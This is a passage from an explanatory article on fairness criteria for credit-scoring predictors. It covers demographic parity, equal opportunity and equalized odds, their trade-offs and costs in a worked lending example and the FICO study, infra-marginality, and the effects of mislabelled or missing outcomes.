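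Hardt and colleagues treat this as a serious flaw in demographic parity, since a predictor that is right about everyone "can hardly be considered discriminatory". That argument is weaker if the difference in base rates is unjust. They also point out that equal opportunity becomes easier to satisfy as a predictor becomes more accurate, which gives the lender a reason to collect better information. This is not true of demographic parity, because if the predictor in the example made no mistakes, the gap in true positive rates would vanish but a 21-point gap in approval rates would remain.

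### Meeting one criterion at a time

Suppose the lender keeps approving the 600 people in Group A's high band and changes only its rule for Group B. The table shows what the lender would have to do to satisfy each criterion.

| Rule | Approved per 1,000 | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, unchanged | 600 | 60.0% | 73.0% | 23.1% |
| Group B, same cut-off as Group A | 300 | 30.0% | 50.9% | 6.4% |
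| Group B, equal opportunity | 495 | 49.5% | 73.0% | 22.9% |
| Group B, demographic parity | 600 | 60.0% | 84.9% | 31.9% |
| Group B, both criteria | 600 | 60.0% | 73.0% | 45.4% |

To satisfy demographic parity, the lender approves everyone in Group B's high and middle bands. These 600 people include 450 of the group's 530 repayers, or 84.9%. An applicant who would repay now has a better chance of approval in Group B than in Group A, where the lender still refuses 200 repayers because they are in the middle or low band.

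To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender has to approve about 387 of Group B's repayers. The high band contains 270 of them. The other 117 have to come from the middle band, where 60% of applicants would repay, so the lender approves about 195 people there. The score doesn't distinguish between applicants in the middle band, so the lender would have to choose by lot or find more information. Group B's approval rate is then 49.5%, 10.5 points below Group A's.

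Both rules help Group B compared with the common cut-off, but under demographic parity the lender approves roughly 105 middle-band applicants whom it refuses under equal opportunity. If it approves them, repayers in Group A can object that they have a lower chance of a loan than repayers in Group B. If it refuses them, Group B still receives fewer loans per applicant than Group A.

### Meeting both criteria

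The last row of the table satisfies both criteria. The lender approves 600 people in Group B, as demographic parity requires, but only 387 of them can be repayers, because approving more repayers would raise Group B's true positive rate above Group A's. The other 213 approvals must go to people who would default. In Group A, the same approval rate and true positive rate result in only 60 approvals for people who would default.

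The lender can reach this result only by going against its own scores. If it keeps approving everyone in Group B's high band, it must approve about 158 people in the low band while refusing 158 in the middle band, who are three times as likely to repay. It could instead refuse about 90 people in the high band and approve 90 in the low band. Either way, it would lose money on Group B as a whole, and the people it wrongly refused would have good reason to complain.

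The same pattern holds in general. Let *q* be the approval rate and *t* the true positive rate that both groups share. Rearranging the equation for the approval rate gives:

false positive rate = *t* − (*t* − *q*) ÷ (1 − base rate)

In the example, *t* − *q* is 13.0 points. Dividing this by the default rates, 26% for Group A and 47% for Group B, gives 49.9 and 27.6 points. Subtracting these from 73.0% gives false positive rates of 23.1% and 45.4%. Whenever *q* is below *t*, the group with the lower base rate must have the higher false positive rate, because the amount subtracted is smaller. The approval rate *q* is an average of the true and false positive rates, so it is below *t* whenever the lender approves repayers more often than defaulters. The result therefore holds for every predictor that is better than chance.

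The lender could still approve applicants in order of score within each group and meet both criteria if it also changed its cut-off for Group A, but it would have to approve most applicants. Apart from approving everyone or no one, only one pair of cut-offs works in this example. The lender approves about 875 people in each group. In Group A, it approves everyone in the high band and most of the middle band. In Group B, it approves everyone in the top two bands and most of the low band. The true positive rate is then 95.3% in both groups. The false positive rates are 65.4% in Group A and 78.8% in Group B, so the general rule still holds.

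A higher false positive rate means more loans for Group B. Whether this is an advantage depends on how a default affects the borrower, which the rates do not measure.

### Adding equal false positive rates

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, work out what the stricter criterion of equalized odds implies for approvals. They write the approval equation once for each group, using the same true and false positive rates, and subtract one from the other:

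gap in approval rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

Demographic parity requires the left-hand side to be zero. The right-hand side is zero only if the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions are no better than chance at separating them. If the base rates differ, only such a rule can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. For example, if a lender approved a random 60% of each group, its approval, true positive and false positive rates would all be 60% in both groups.

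The equation also gives the size of the conflict. Group A's true and false positive rates differ by 49.9 points. If a lender applied those rates to both groups, the approval gap would be that difference multiplied by the 21-point gap in base rates, or 10.5 points. The equal opportunity rule in the table comes very close to this case because its false positive rates for the two groups happen to be within 0.2 points of each other. Under equalized odds, a more accurate predictor has a larger approval gap because its true and false positive rates are further apart.

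### The Dutch analysis and its recommendations

Bargh and colleagues show the same result as Garg and colleagues on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. All the rules that approve a given share of a group lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the group's base rate. In the lending example, the line for approving 60% of Group B is steeper than the line for approving 60% of Group A. The lines cross only where the true and false positive rates are both 60%. Equalized odds requires the two groups to be at the same point, so the lottery is the only rule that satisfies it while approving 60% of each group.

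They illustrate this with an invented bank that receives more mortgage applications than it can investigate and uses a predictor to choose which ones to consider. A third of the 6,000 applicants who are experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 who are young workers. The table gives the results for experienced workers first and young workers second.

| What the bank equalises | Share chosen | True positive rate | False positive rate |
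|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by choosing at random | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| True and false positive rates | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Shares chosen and true positive rates | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |
| Shares chosen and false positive rates | 35%, 35% | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% |

The third row combines demographic parity and equal opportunity. As in the lending example, the group with the lower base rate has the higher false positive rate. In the last row, equalising false positive rates instead moves the disparity to the true positive rates, which disadvantages experienced workers who would repay.

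Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before enforcing demographic parity or drawing conclusions from it. An audit that finds equal approval rates may miss large differences in error rates, and a predictor with unequal approval rates may have equal error rates. They criticise the Dutch human rights institute's framework for recommending demographic parity without explicitly mentioning false positives or false negatives. They also argue that testing a predictor during development is not enough, because the people it later assesses may have different base rates. They think the best remedy is to address the social causes of the difference in base rates. If that difference remains and both demographic parity and equalized odds are essential, random selection is the only option left.

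These recommendations can be hard to follow. Random selection is practical for choosing files to inspect, but a lender that granted loans at random would no longer be using the predictor. Checking base rates requires some knowledge of true outcomes, and organisations often use demographic parity because they lack it. Bargh and colleagues accept this and suggest that auditors at least estimate whether a difference is likely. Even a rough estimate would help an auditor interpret a gap in approval rates, though an estimate based on biased records could wrongly make the gap look justified.

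### A minimum number of errors

Demographic parity also limits how accurate a predictor can be. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their repayment rates. A group's error rate is the share of all its applicants who get the wrong decision, counting both those who are refused but would have repaid and those who are approved but default.

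If 74% of Group A and 53% of Group B would repay, and the lender approves 60% of each group, it must refuse repayers who make up at least 14% of Group A and approve defaulters who make up at least 7% of Group B. These minimum error rates add up to 21%, the gap in base rates. Any other shared approval rate between 53% and 74% gives the same total, and a rate outside that range gives a higher one. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 10.5% or more.

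In the lending example, the demographic parity rule gives the wrong decision in 26% of cases in Group A and 23% in Group B. These error rates add up to 49%, more than twice the minimum, because most of the errors come from the imprecise score. The total is higher under the common cut-off, at 55%, because the lender refuses middle-band applicants even though most of them would repay. The lender refuses them because a default costs it twice as much as a repaid loan earns, whereas Zhao and Gordon's measure counts both kinds of error equally.

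A fairer comparison is with a lender that wants to make as few errors as possible. It would approve the high and middle bands in both groups, with error rates of 20% and 23%, which total 43%. Under demographic parity, the lowest total it could achieve is 49%, an increase of 6 points. Zhao and Gordon's result gives a lower bound on this total, and a predictor far above the bound may lose little accuracy by adopting demographic parity.

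Their experiment is consistent with this. They trained neural networks on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. To reduce the gap in positive predictions between the sexes, they trained a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate. Without the penalty, the gap was 18.9 points and the two error rates added up to 27.5%. A fairly strong penalty cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised that sum to 29.5%. The strongest penalty cut the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the sum to 36.0%.

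When parity is only approximate, the minimum falls by the size of the approval gap. In the example, a 10-point gap would lower the minimum from 21% to 11%.

### The related results on calibration

Two better-known impossibility results concern calibration rather than demographic parity. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score calibrated within groups can give repayers the same average score in both groups, and do the same for defaulters, only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. If base rates differ and the same share of approved applicants repays in each group, an imperfect predictor cannot have both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Both papers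 responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that people rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides. In the lending example, the common cut-off also produces different error rates in the two groups, although 90% of approved applicants repay in each.

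Garg and colleagues point out that Chouldechova's result does not rule out equal opportunity on its own, because equal opportunity allows false positive rates to differ. In the example, the lender could still approve only high-band applicants but accept just 419 of the 600 in Group A. The true positive rate would then be 50.9% in both groups, and 90% of loans would be repaid in each. The false positive rate would be 16.1% in Group A and 6.4% in Group B. This would satisfy equal opportunity by treating Group A worse, without benefiting anyone in Group B.

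A calibrated score can also produce equal approval rates at a particular cut-off. Garg and colleagues describe a calibrated score for two groups of 100 applicants each, where 56 people in one group and 51 in the other would repay. One cut-off approves 60 people in each group, while a slightly higher one approves 40 in the first group and 20 in the second. The impossibility results for scores may therefore be stricter than a lender needs, because a lender has to choose only one cut-off, or one for each group.

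### How much approximate versions allow

These proofs all assume exact equality, which few people demand in practice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) treats an approval gap below 10 points as broadly acceptable, but notes that this is a research convention with no legal force.

By that standard, the conflict in the lending example nearly disappears. Suppose the lender keeps its rule for Group A and approves 540 people in Group B, between the 495 that equal opportunity requires and the 600 that demographic parity requires. The approval gap is 6.0 points, the gap in true positive rates is 5.1 and the gap in false positive rates is 3.7. The lender can still approve people in order of score within each group. Every ten additional approvals in Group B would narrow the approval gap by 1 point and widen the gap in true positive rates by 1.1 points,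 so the lender can choose how to divide the disparity between the two criteria.

A larger gap in base rates leaves less room for compromise. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove this in *The Pokémon Theorem* for predictors built on features altered to hide group membership. If the features hide the group only partly, they can keep some predictive value, but the larger the gap in base rates, the more fairness a developer must give up to keep the same predictive value. If the features hide the group completely, both overall and among people with the same outcome, they lose all predictive value.

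Other research on approximate fairness deals mainly with calibration and error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but how near depends on the tolerance. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of true positive rates, false positive rates and repayment rates among approved applicants that two groups could have. When they let each rate differ between the groups by up to 10 points instead of requiring equality, the number of possible combinations on their grid rose from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were still possible when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

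Bell and colleagues also found more combinations for more accurate predictors. But greater accuracy worsens the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, because it widens the approval gap.

A predictor may not be able to achieve a combination of rates that is possible in principle. Bell and colleagues searched real datasets, using the known outcomes, for sets of people whose selection would satisfy the criteria. They sometimes found one despite a large difference in base rates, as in a US dataset on commuting times where racial groups differed by up to 20.6 points. They found no suitable set of any size in a Ukrainian dataset of German exam results, where rural and urban students differed by 18.4 points. Even where a set exists, a lender may be unable to find it because it does not yet know who will repay.

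Lenders can also apply different criteria to scores and decisions. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 under what conditions a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates. The equal opportunity rule in the lending example comes close to this, since the score stays calibrated and both error rates are almost the same across groups. However, 78% of Group B's loans would be repaid, compared with 90% of Group A's.

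*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for approximately satisfying demographic parity, equalized odds and equal repayment rates at each score, all at the same time. The method takes an existing predictor and randomly moves some people into neighbouring score bins, with different probabilities for each group. In one test it cut the demographic parity gap from 2.1 to 1.1 points and the equalized odds gap from 3.3 to 1.4 points, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap in repayment rates rose from 14.7 to 15.5 points. The first two gaps were small to begin with, partly because Hsu and colleagues report the largest difference in any single score bin. Small differences in several bins can add up to a much larger gap in approvals once a lender chooses a cut-off.

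## Setting cut-offs to meet each criterion, and what it costs

A lender can satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity by keeping its existing predictor and using a different cut-off for each group. Whether US lending law allows this is uncertain, but the best-known estimates of what the criteria cost assume the lender can do it.

### From a score to a cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues describe a method that works with any score. The lender takes past cases for which it knows the score, the group and the outcome. For each group, it plots the false positive rate at every possible cut-off on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The resulting line is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the lending example, each curve passes through four points.

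| Who the lender approves | Group A, false positive rate | Group A, true positive rate | Group B, false positive rate | Group B, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High band | 23.1% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 50.9% |
| High and middle bands | 69.2% | 97.3% | 31.9% | 84.9% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lender can reach the points in between by approving a random share of a band. If it approves everyone in the high band and a random half of the middle band, it ends up halfway between the second and third points.

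To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks a target true positive rate and draws a horizontal line across the graph at that height. Each group's cut-off is where the line meets that group's curve. A line at 73.0% meets Group A's curve exactly at the high-band cut-off. It meets Group B's curve about 65% of the way from the second point to the third, so the lender approves Group B's high band and about 65% of its middle band.

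The lender then works out the profit, tries other targets and keeps the most profitable one, which is 73.0% in the example. With a lower target, the lender would make fewer losing loans in Group B's middle band but give up more profit in Group A's high band. A higher target would add losing loans in both groups.

Demographic parity is simpler to meet. The lender ranks the applicants in each group by score and approves the same percentage from the top of each list. The lender needs repayment data only to find the most profitable percentage, which is 60% in the example.

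Equal opportunity can be met without randomness if the score is fine-grained, because the true positive rate then varies continuously with the cut-off, so each group has a cut-off that gives the chosen rate. The example needs a lottery because its score has only three bands.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point on the graph, and their curves may meet only at the two ends or at an unprofitable point. In the example, they cross where the lender would approve 90% of repayers and 56% of defaulters, for a profit of only about 332. To do better, the lender must use a point below at least one of the curves. It can do this by setting two cut-offs for a group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one and choosing at random in between. This deliberately makes decisions less accurate for the group whose outcomes are easier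 to predict at that point. In the example, the change is tiny and leaves a profit of 590, but it can be expensive when the curves are far apart.

Randomness has practical drawbacks too. Two applicants from the same group with the same score can get different decisions. Narla found that a widely used program for setting group cut-offs gave different results on identical runs, because nobody had fixed the starting point of its random number generator.

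### Why the lender need not start again

Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender cannot do better by designing a fair predictor from scratch than by setting cut-offs on the original score, provided that score equals the applicant's true chance of repayment given everything on file, including their group.

The proof starts with any rule that uses the whole application and satisfies the chosen criterion. Before applying the rule, the lender swaps each applicant's file for the file of a random person from the same group with the same score. The two people are equally likely to repay, so across all applicants the swap leaves the approval rates, error rates and expected profit unchanged. But the decision now depends only on the applicant's score and group, so the lender did not need the rest of the file.

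The argument applies to every criterion that uses only decisions, outcomes and groups, including demographic parity. Real scores fall short of the best possible score, but Hardt and colleagues also prove that a score close to it leads to a rule close to the best fair rule. They measure closeness by the largest difference between the two scores' true or false positive rates at any cut-off.

With group cut-offs, the lender still favours the more creditworthy applicants within each group, but other criteria can reverse this order. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that if a criterion requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in every group, the most profitable rule may approve the people in one group who are most likely to default and refuse those most likely to repay.

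### Profits in the lending example

The common cut-off earns a profit of 630. Each middle-band loan loses 0.2 on average. Equal opportunity adds about 195 of these loans in Group B, which reduces the profit by 6%, to about 591. Demographic parity adds 300 in Group B, which reduces it by 10%, to 570.

These costs are low because middle-band loans come close to breaking even. The two criteria would cost far more if the additional borrowers were much riskier or if each default were more expensive.

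### The 2016 study of FICO scores

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had gathered for a report to Congress. They call these FICO scores, after the best-known American brand of credit score. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the data include the distribution of scores and the default rate at each score for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

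Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their standard loans, and 82% of people with that score did not default on any account. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, which makes approving someone who defaults about 4.6 times as costly as refusing someone who would repay. They then found the most profitable cut-offs under each rule.

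| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| Same cut-off for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters under the race-blind cut-off, but an easier time under demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

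The percentages depend heavily on how the calculation is set up. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because it makes the differences between the criteria easier to see. Such defaults are much more common than default on a particular new loan, which they put at about 2% for people at the 620 cut-off. The data cover people who had credit scores but were not necessarily applying for a loan, and the calculation treats every loan as having the same size and price.

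The break-even point matters most. Suppose a default cost the lender in the earlier example 4.6 instead of 2, as in the FICO study, while a repaid loan still earned 1.

| Rule | Profit if a default costs 2 | Approvals, A and B | Profit if a default costs 4.6 | Approvals, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 630 | 600 and 300 | 400 | 600 and 300 |
| Equal opportunity | 591 | 600 and 495 | 320 | 419 and 300 |
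| Demographic parity | 570 | 600 and 600 | 267 | 300 and 300 |

Equal opportunity now costs 20% of the profit and demographic parity 33%. Middle-band loans have become so unprofitable that the lender now meets the criteria by refusing people in Group A instead of approving more in Group B. It switches once a default costs about three times what a repaid loan earns. Above that point, Group B gains nothing from a lender that maximises profit under either criterion. A regulator who wants to widen access to credit would therefore need to add a requirement, for instance that no group's approval rate may fall.

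Researchers still use the 2003 scores to simulate what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a loan. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) also uses them to find the most accurate decisions that mean the same thing in each group.

### Other estimates of the cost

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, found a much lower cost. They used a random sample of US credit files from 2000 to 2021 to compare residents of low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. They counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on any account within two years as a defaulter. In their simulation, a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned. In one period, a single cut-off on a machine learning score approved 91% of repayers in other neighbourhoods and 85% in the poorer ones. Across all periods tested, closing the gap cost about 0.6% of simulated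 profit.

A default cost almost as much in this study as in the FICO study, so the difference probably comes from the groups. The initial gap of 6 percentage points was small, and neighbourhoods contain a wide mix of borrowers. Meursault and colleagues also left the cut-off for other neighbourhoods unchanged, so that no one there would lose access to credit. They note that the original method would have raised that cut-off slightly and preserved a little more profit.

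The gain from a better model can exceed a cost this small. When Meursault and colleagues replaced a traditional statistical model with machine learning and closed a 7-point gap in true positive rates at the same time, profit still rose from just under 99% of the maximum to just under 99.5%. A lender already using machine learning would not have this gain to offset the cost.

More recent comparisons add little evidence about profit. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (Bansal, 2025) simulates a lender with artificial data. The lender lost $450,000 when it equalised approval rates by race, and $365,000 when it aimed for equal true positive rates. By gender, the losses were similar, at $398,000 and $404,000. But the lender lost $180,000 even without any fairness rule and would have done better to make no loans at all, so the results are of little use for judging what either criterion would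 cost a lender that sets its cut-offs sensibly.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the drawbacks of fairness are smaller than people assume, and reports equivalent results for US mortgage applications from 2019. It also finds that false positives increase. These errors are the expensive ones for a lender, so a predictor can keep its overall accuracy and still lose money. The mortgage data record lenders' decisions, not whether borrowers repaid, so they can't show the effect on profit.

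### Changing the data or the training instead

Adjusting cut-offs is called post-processing because it happens after the predictor has been trained. The alternatives are to change the training data (pre-processing) or the training itself (in-processing). According to *Ensuring fairness in credit scoring* (2025), some lenders adjust a model's outputs after development, while others are looking for ways to build fairness into training.

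Reweighting, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed, is a common form of pre-processing. It gives some past cases more influence in training than others, so that the groups appear to have the same repayment rate. In the lending example, 63.5% of all applicants would repay. To bring both groups to that rate, the developer counts each Group B repayer as 1.20 people and each Group B defaulter as 0.78; each Group A repayer as 0.86 and each Group A defaulter as 1.40.

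A model whose inputs distinguish the groups will then estimate a 70% chance of repayment for Group B's middle band and 48% for Group A's. Because 70% is above the break-even point of two-thirds, the lender approves 600 people in each group, which happens to satisfy demographic parity exactly. A model whose inputs do not distinguish the groups will estimate 59% for the whole middle band, which is still below break-even, so the lender's decisions will not change. Reweighting therefore works here only because the model treats the groups differently, much as separate cut-offs do.

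In-processing usually adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, so that training balances errors against the gap between groups. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) applies this to 150,000 credit records, penalising differences in error rates between age groups. Without the penalty, the gap was 12.7 points. As the penalty increased, the model's weighted error stayed almost constant over a wide range. The model used age only during training, so a lender could apply it without knowing a new applicant's age, whereas separate cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

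Developers can also impose a strict limit. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final step to a model that predicts loan defaults by small businesses. This step changes the predictions as little as possible while keeping the average for rural businesses within 0.01 of the average for others, and does the same for new and established businesses. Equal averages do not guarantee equal approval rates. If one group's scores are all close to the average and the other's are widely spread, lenders who set a cut-off above the average will approve more of the second group.

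A lender can also look for the variables responsible for a gap. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* presents a test that identifies these variables, and uses them to find a better balance between fairness and performance.

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (*Fairness in Credit Scoring*, 2021) compared methods of all three kinds on seven credit datasets, using profit as one measure. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports that Kozodoi et al. considered equalized odds particularly suitable for credit because it accounts for both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, which have different costs.

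A lender can apply post-processing to a score it buys from another company without seeing how the score works, but this does not always reduce disparity. Narla set group cut-offs for several models in eight evaluations, including two with lending data. Among the 14 cases where approval rates (or their equivalent) initially differed by more than 20 points, the adjustment reduced the disparity in nine. Among the four where they differed by less than 5 points, it made the disparity worse in three. All five failures in the first set disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data that the model had not seen in training. A lender that skips these steps may choose cut-offs that work on old cases but not on new applicants.

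### Who pays for poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from applicants to the lender. A profit-maximising lender will refuse people when it cannot tell whether they would repay, and it may not find it worthwhile to learn more about a small group. Under equal opportunity, a lender that cannot tell a group's repayers from its defaulters must approve more defaulters to reach enough repayers. It absorbs the resulting losses, so it gains from collecting better information.

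The lending example supports the argument but suggests that the effect may be small. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would earn 1,270 with or without equal opportunity. That is 640 more than it earns with its current predictions under a common cut-off, and 679 more than it earns with them under equal opportunity. Under demographic parity, perfect prediction would raise its earnings by only 490, to 1,060. Compared with a common cut-off, equal opportunity strengthens the incentive to improve prediction by 6%, while demographic parity weakens it by nearly a quarter.

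Changing the cut-offs can harm applicants as well as the lender. Of the 195 additional borrowers in Group B, about 78 would default, which could leave them with fees and damaged credit records. Similarly, when Meursault and colleagues equalised true positive rates in their data, the share of people in poorer neighbourhoods who were wrongly rated as good risks rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. If defaults are expensive enough that the lender cuts approvals in Group A instead, it would refuse about 181 high-band applicants, 163 of whom would have repaid.

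### The objection from infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that differences in error rates are poor evidence of unfair treatment. They would judge whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard by looking at applicants at the margin, who are only just approved or refused. A true positive rate is calculated over everyone in a group who would repay, including those far from the cut-off. It therefore depends on how risk is distributed within the group and can differ between groups even if the lender applies the same standard to everyone. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

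The common cut-off in the lending example fits this description. To equalise the true positive rates, the lender has to abandon that cut-off and approve some Group B applicants with a 60% chance of repayment while refusing all Group A applicants with the same chance.

In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in which testing two groups at equal rates would harm both. They estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 US adults. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, as earlier researchers had suggested, would mean testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Doctors would then miss some Asian Americans at higher risk and give some white Americans a test they did not need.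 Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every possible set of risk distributions, the best decision rule violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the same reasoning to the claim about incentives, arguing that an error gap does not show that the decision-maker has worse information about one group. In data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, predictions of violent reoffending were about equally good for Black and white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but the false positive rates were very different. The researchers could equalise those rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, which lowered the AUC for that group to 0.57, barely better than chance.

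The lending example has the same features. Its score predicts repayment slightly better in Group B, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.78, yet the lender refuses more of the applicants in that group who would repay. If the lender merged Group B's high and middle bands, it would treat all 600 applicants in them as having a 75% chance of repayment and approve them all. It would then satisfy demographic parity with a common cut-off, but only because it had discarded information about who is likely to repay.

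*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) replies that the problem shrinks as predictions improve, because a measure of its size stays close to the predictor's error rate. A lender that could identify every repayer would have no infra-marginality problem with equal opportunity. But the paper also finds that constraining approval rates in artificial data increased both the errors and the degree of infra-marginality by 8% to 10%, which supports the critics.

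Another reply is that a common cut-off is only as fair as the score. A bank with a perfectly calibrated score could still judge applicants only by postcode, ignoring their income and credit history, and refuse nearly everyone in poorer Black neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this and recommend using all the information that improves prediction, which may include the protected attribute. That helps a lender less when the information does not exist. Blattner and Nelson found that US credit scores are less reliable for minority and low-income borrowers, and Hardt and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 2003 scores. Poor information therefore probably contributes to the gap in true positive rates in American lending, and the argument about incentives is stronger there than in the Broward County data.

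Hardt and colleagues concede part of the objection. They say their criteria help find problems that deserve a closer look, but that a violation does not prove unfairness. They also construct two imaginary cases that most people would judge differently, but that no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes could tell apart. In one, the best score adds points for a feature that merely reveals race, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs by race, and the best score is a measure of wealth.

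The dispute is partly about whose complaint matters. A repayer in Group B is more likely to be refused than one in Group A, whatever the shape of the risk distributions. Equal opportunity measures that disadvantage correctly, but it does not show that the lender used a harsher standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different standards might sometimes be justified, for example to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they doubt that equalising error rates is a good way to find the right standards.

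An auditor who wants to know whether a lender applies a harsher standard to one group can look at profits instead. If loans to one group are consistently more profitable, the lender is probably charging that group too much for its level of risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) applied this test to data from a large US online lender, including all the information the lender's model used, and the results suggested that the algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. The test examines only the pricing of loans the lender made, so it cannot show how many of the applicants it rejected in each group would have repaid.

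## What the criteria do when recorded outcomes are wrong

Most of the calculations so far have compared the lender's decisions with what applicants would truly do. A real lender has only its records, which can be wrong because of biased judgements, a badly chosen target or missing outcomes. An auditor can still measure demographic parity correctly, because it requires only approval rates. Measuring equal opportunity requires knowing who would repay, so whether an auditor can still do it correctly depends on which repayers have incorrect records.

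### Mislabelled repayers

In the earlier example of false records, loan officers recorded a third of Group B's repayers as bad risks, whatever their score. The records show 353 repayers instead of 530, and the common cut-off approves 180 of them instead of 270. The recorded true positive rate is still 50.9%, because both counts fall by a third. The rate would change if the officers had made more mistakes in one score band than in another.

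| Group B repayers recorded as defaulters | Recorded repayers | Of these, approved | Recorded true positive rate | Recorded false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 530 | 270 | 50.9% | 6.4% |
| A third, at random | 353 | 180 | 50.9% | 18.6% |
| Half of those in the middle band | 440 | 270 | 61.4% | 5.4% |
| Half of those in the high band | 395 | 135 | 34.2% | 27.3% |

When the errors are in the middle band, the records hide people the lender wrongly refused, so the gap between the groups looks like 12 points when it is 22. A lender that closed the gap on its records would approve about 170 people from Group B's middle band instead of the 195 needed to close the true gap. Group B's true positive rate would then be 70.2%, nearly 3 points below Group A's. Errors in the high band make the gap look larger than it is, at 39 points.

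An auditor cannot tell from the records alone which pattern applies. Officers who distrust a group may still recognise its strongest applicants and misjudge mainly the borderline ones, in which case the records will make the lender look fairer than it is.

Equalized odds is more fragile than equal opportunity because even random errors distort the false positive rate. When the officers misrecord a third of the repayers as defaulters, 90 of those repayers are in the high band. The lender approves these 90, so they are counted as false positives, and the false positive rate appears to be 18.6% instead of 6.4%.

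Records can also be wrong in the other direction, showing some defaulters as having repaid. The recorded true positive rate then becomes a weighted average of the actual true positive rate and the false positive rate, as Sharma and Deshpande (2024) show in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* If a random tenth of Group B's defaulters were recorded as having repaid, the group's recorded rate would fall from 50.9% to 47.3%.

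### Missing outcomes

With selective labels, a lender has repayment records only for the people it approved. If it calculates its true positive rate from those records alone, it will always get 100%, because everyone in them was approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap measured this way is therefore always zero, whatever the true gap is. They leave demographic parity out of their study because a lender can measure it directly.

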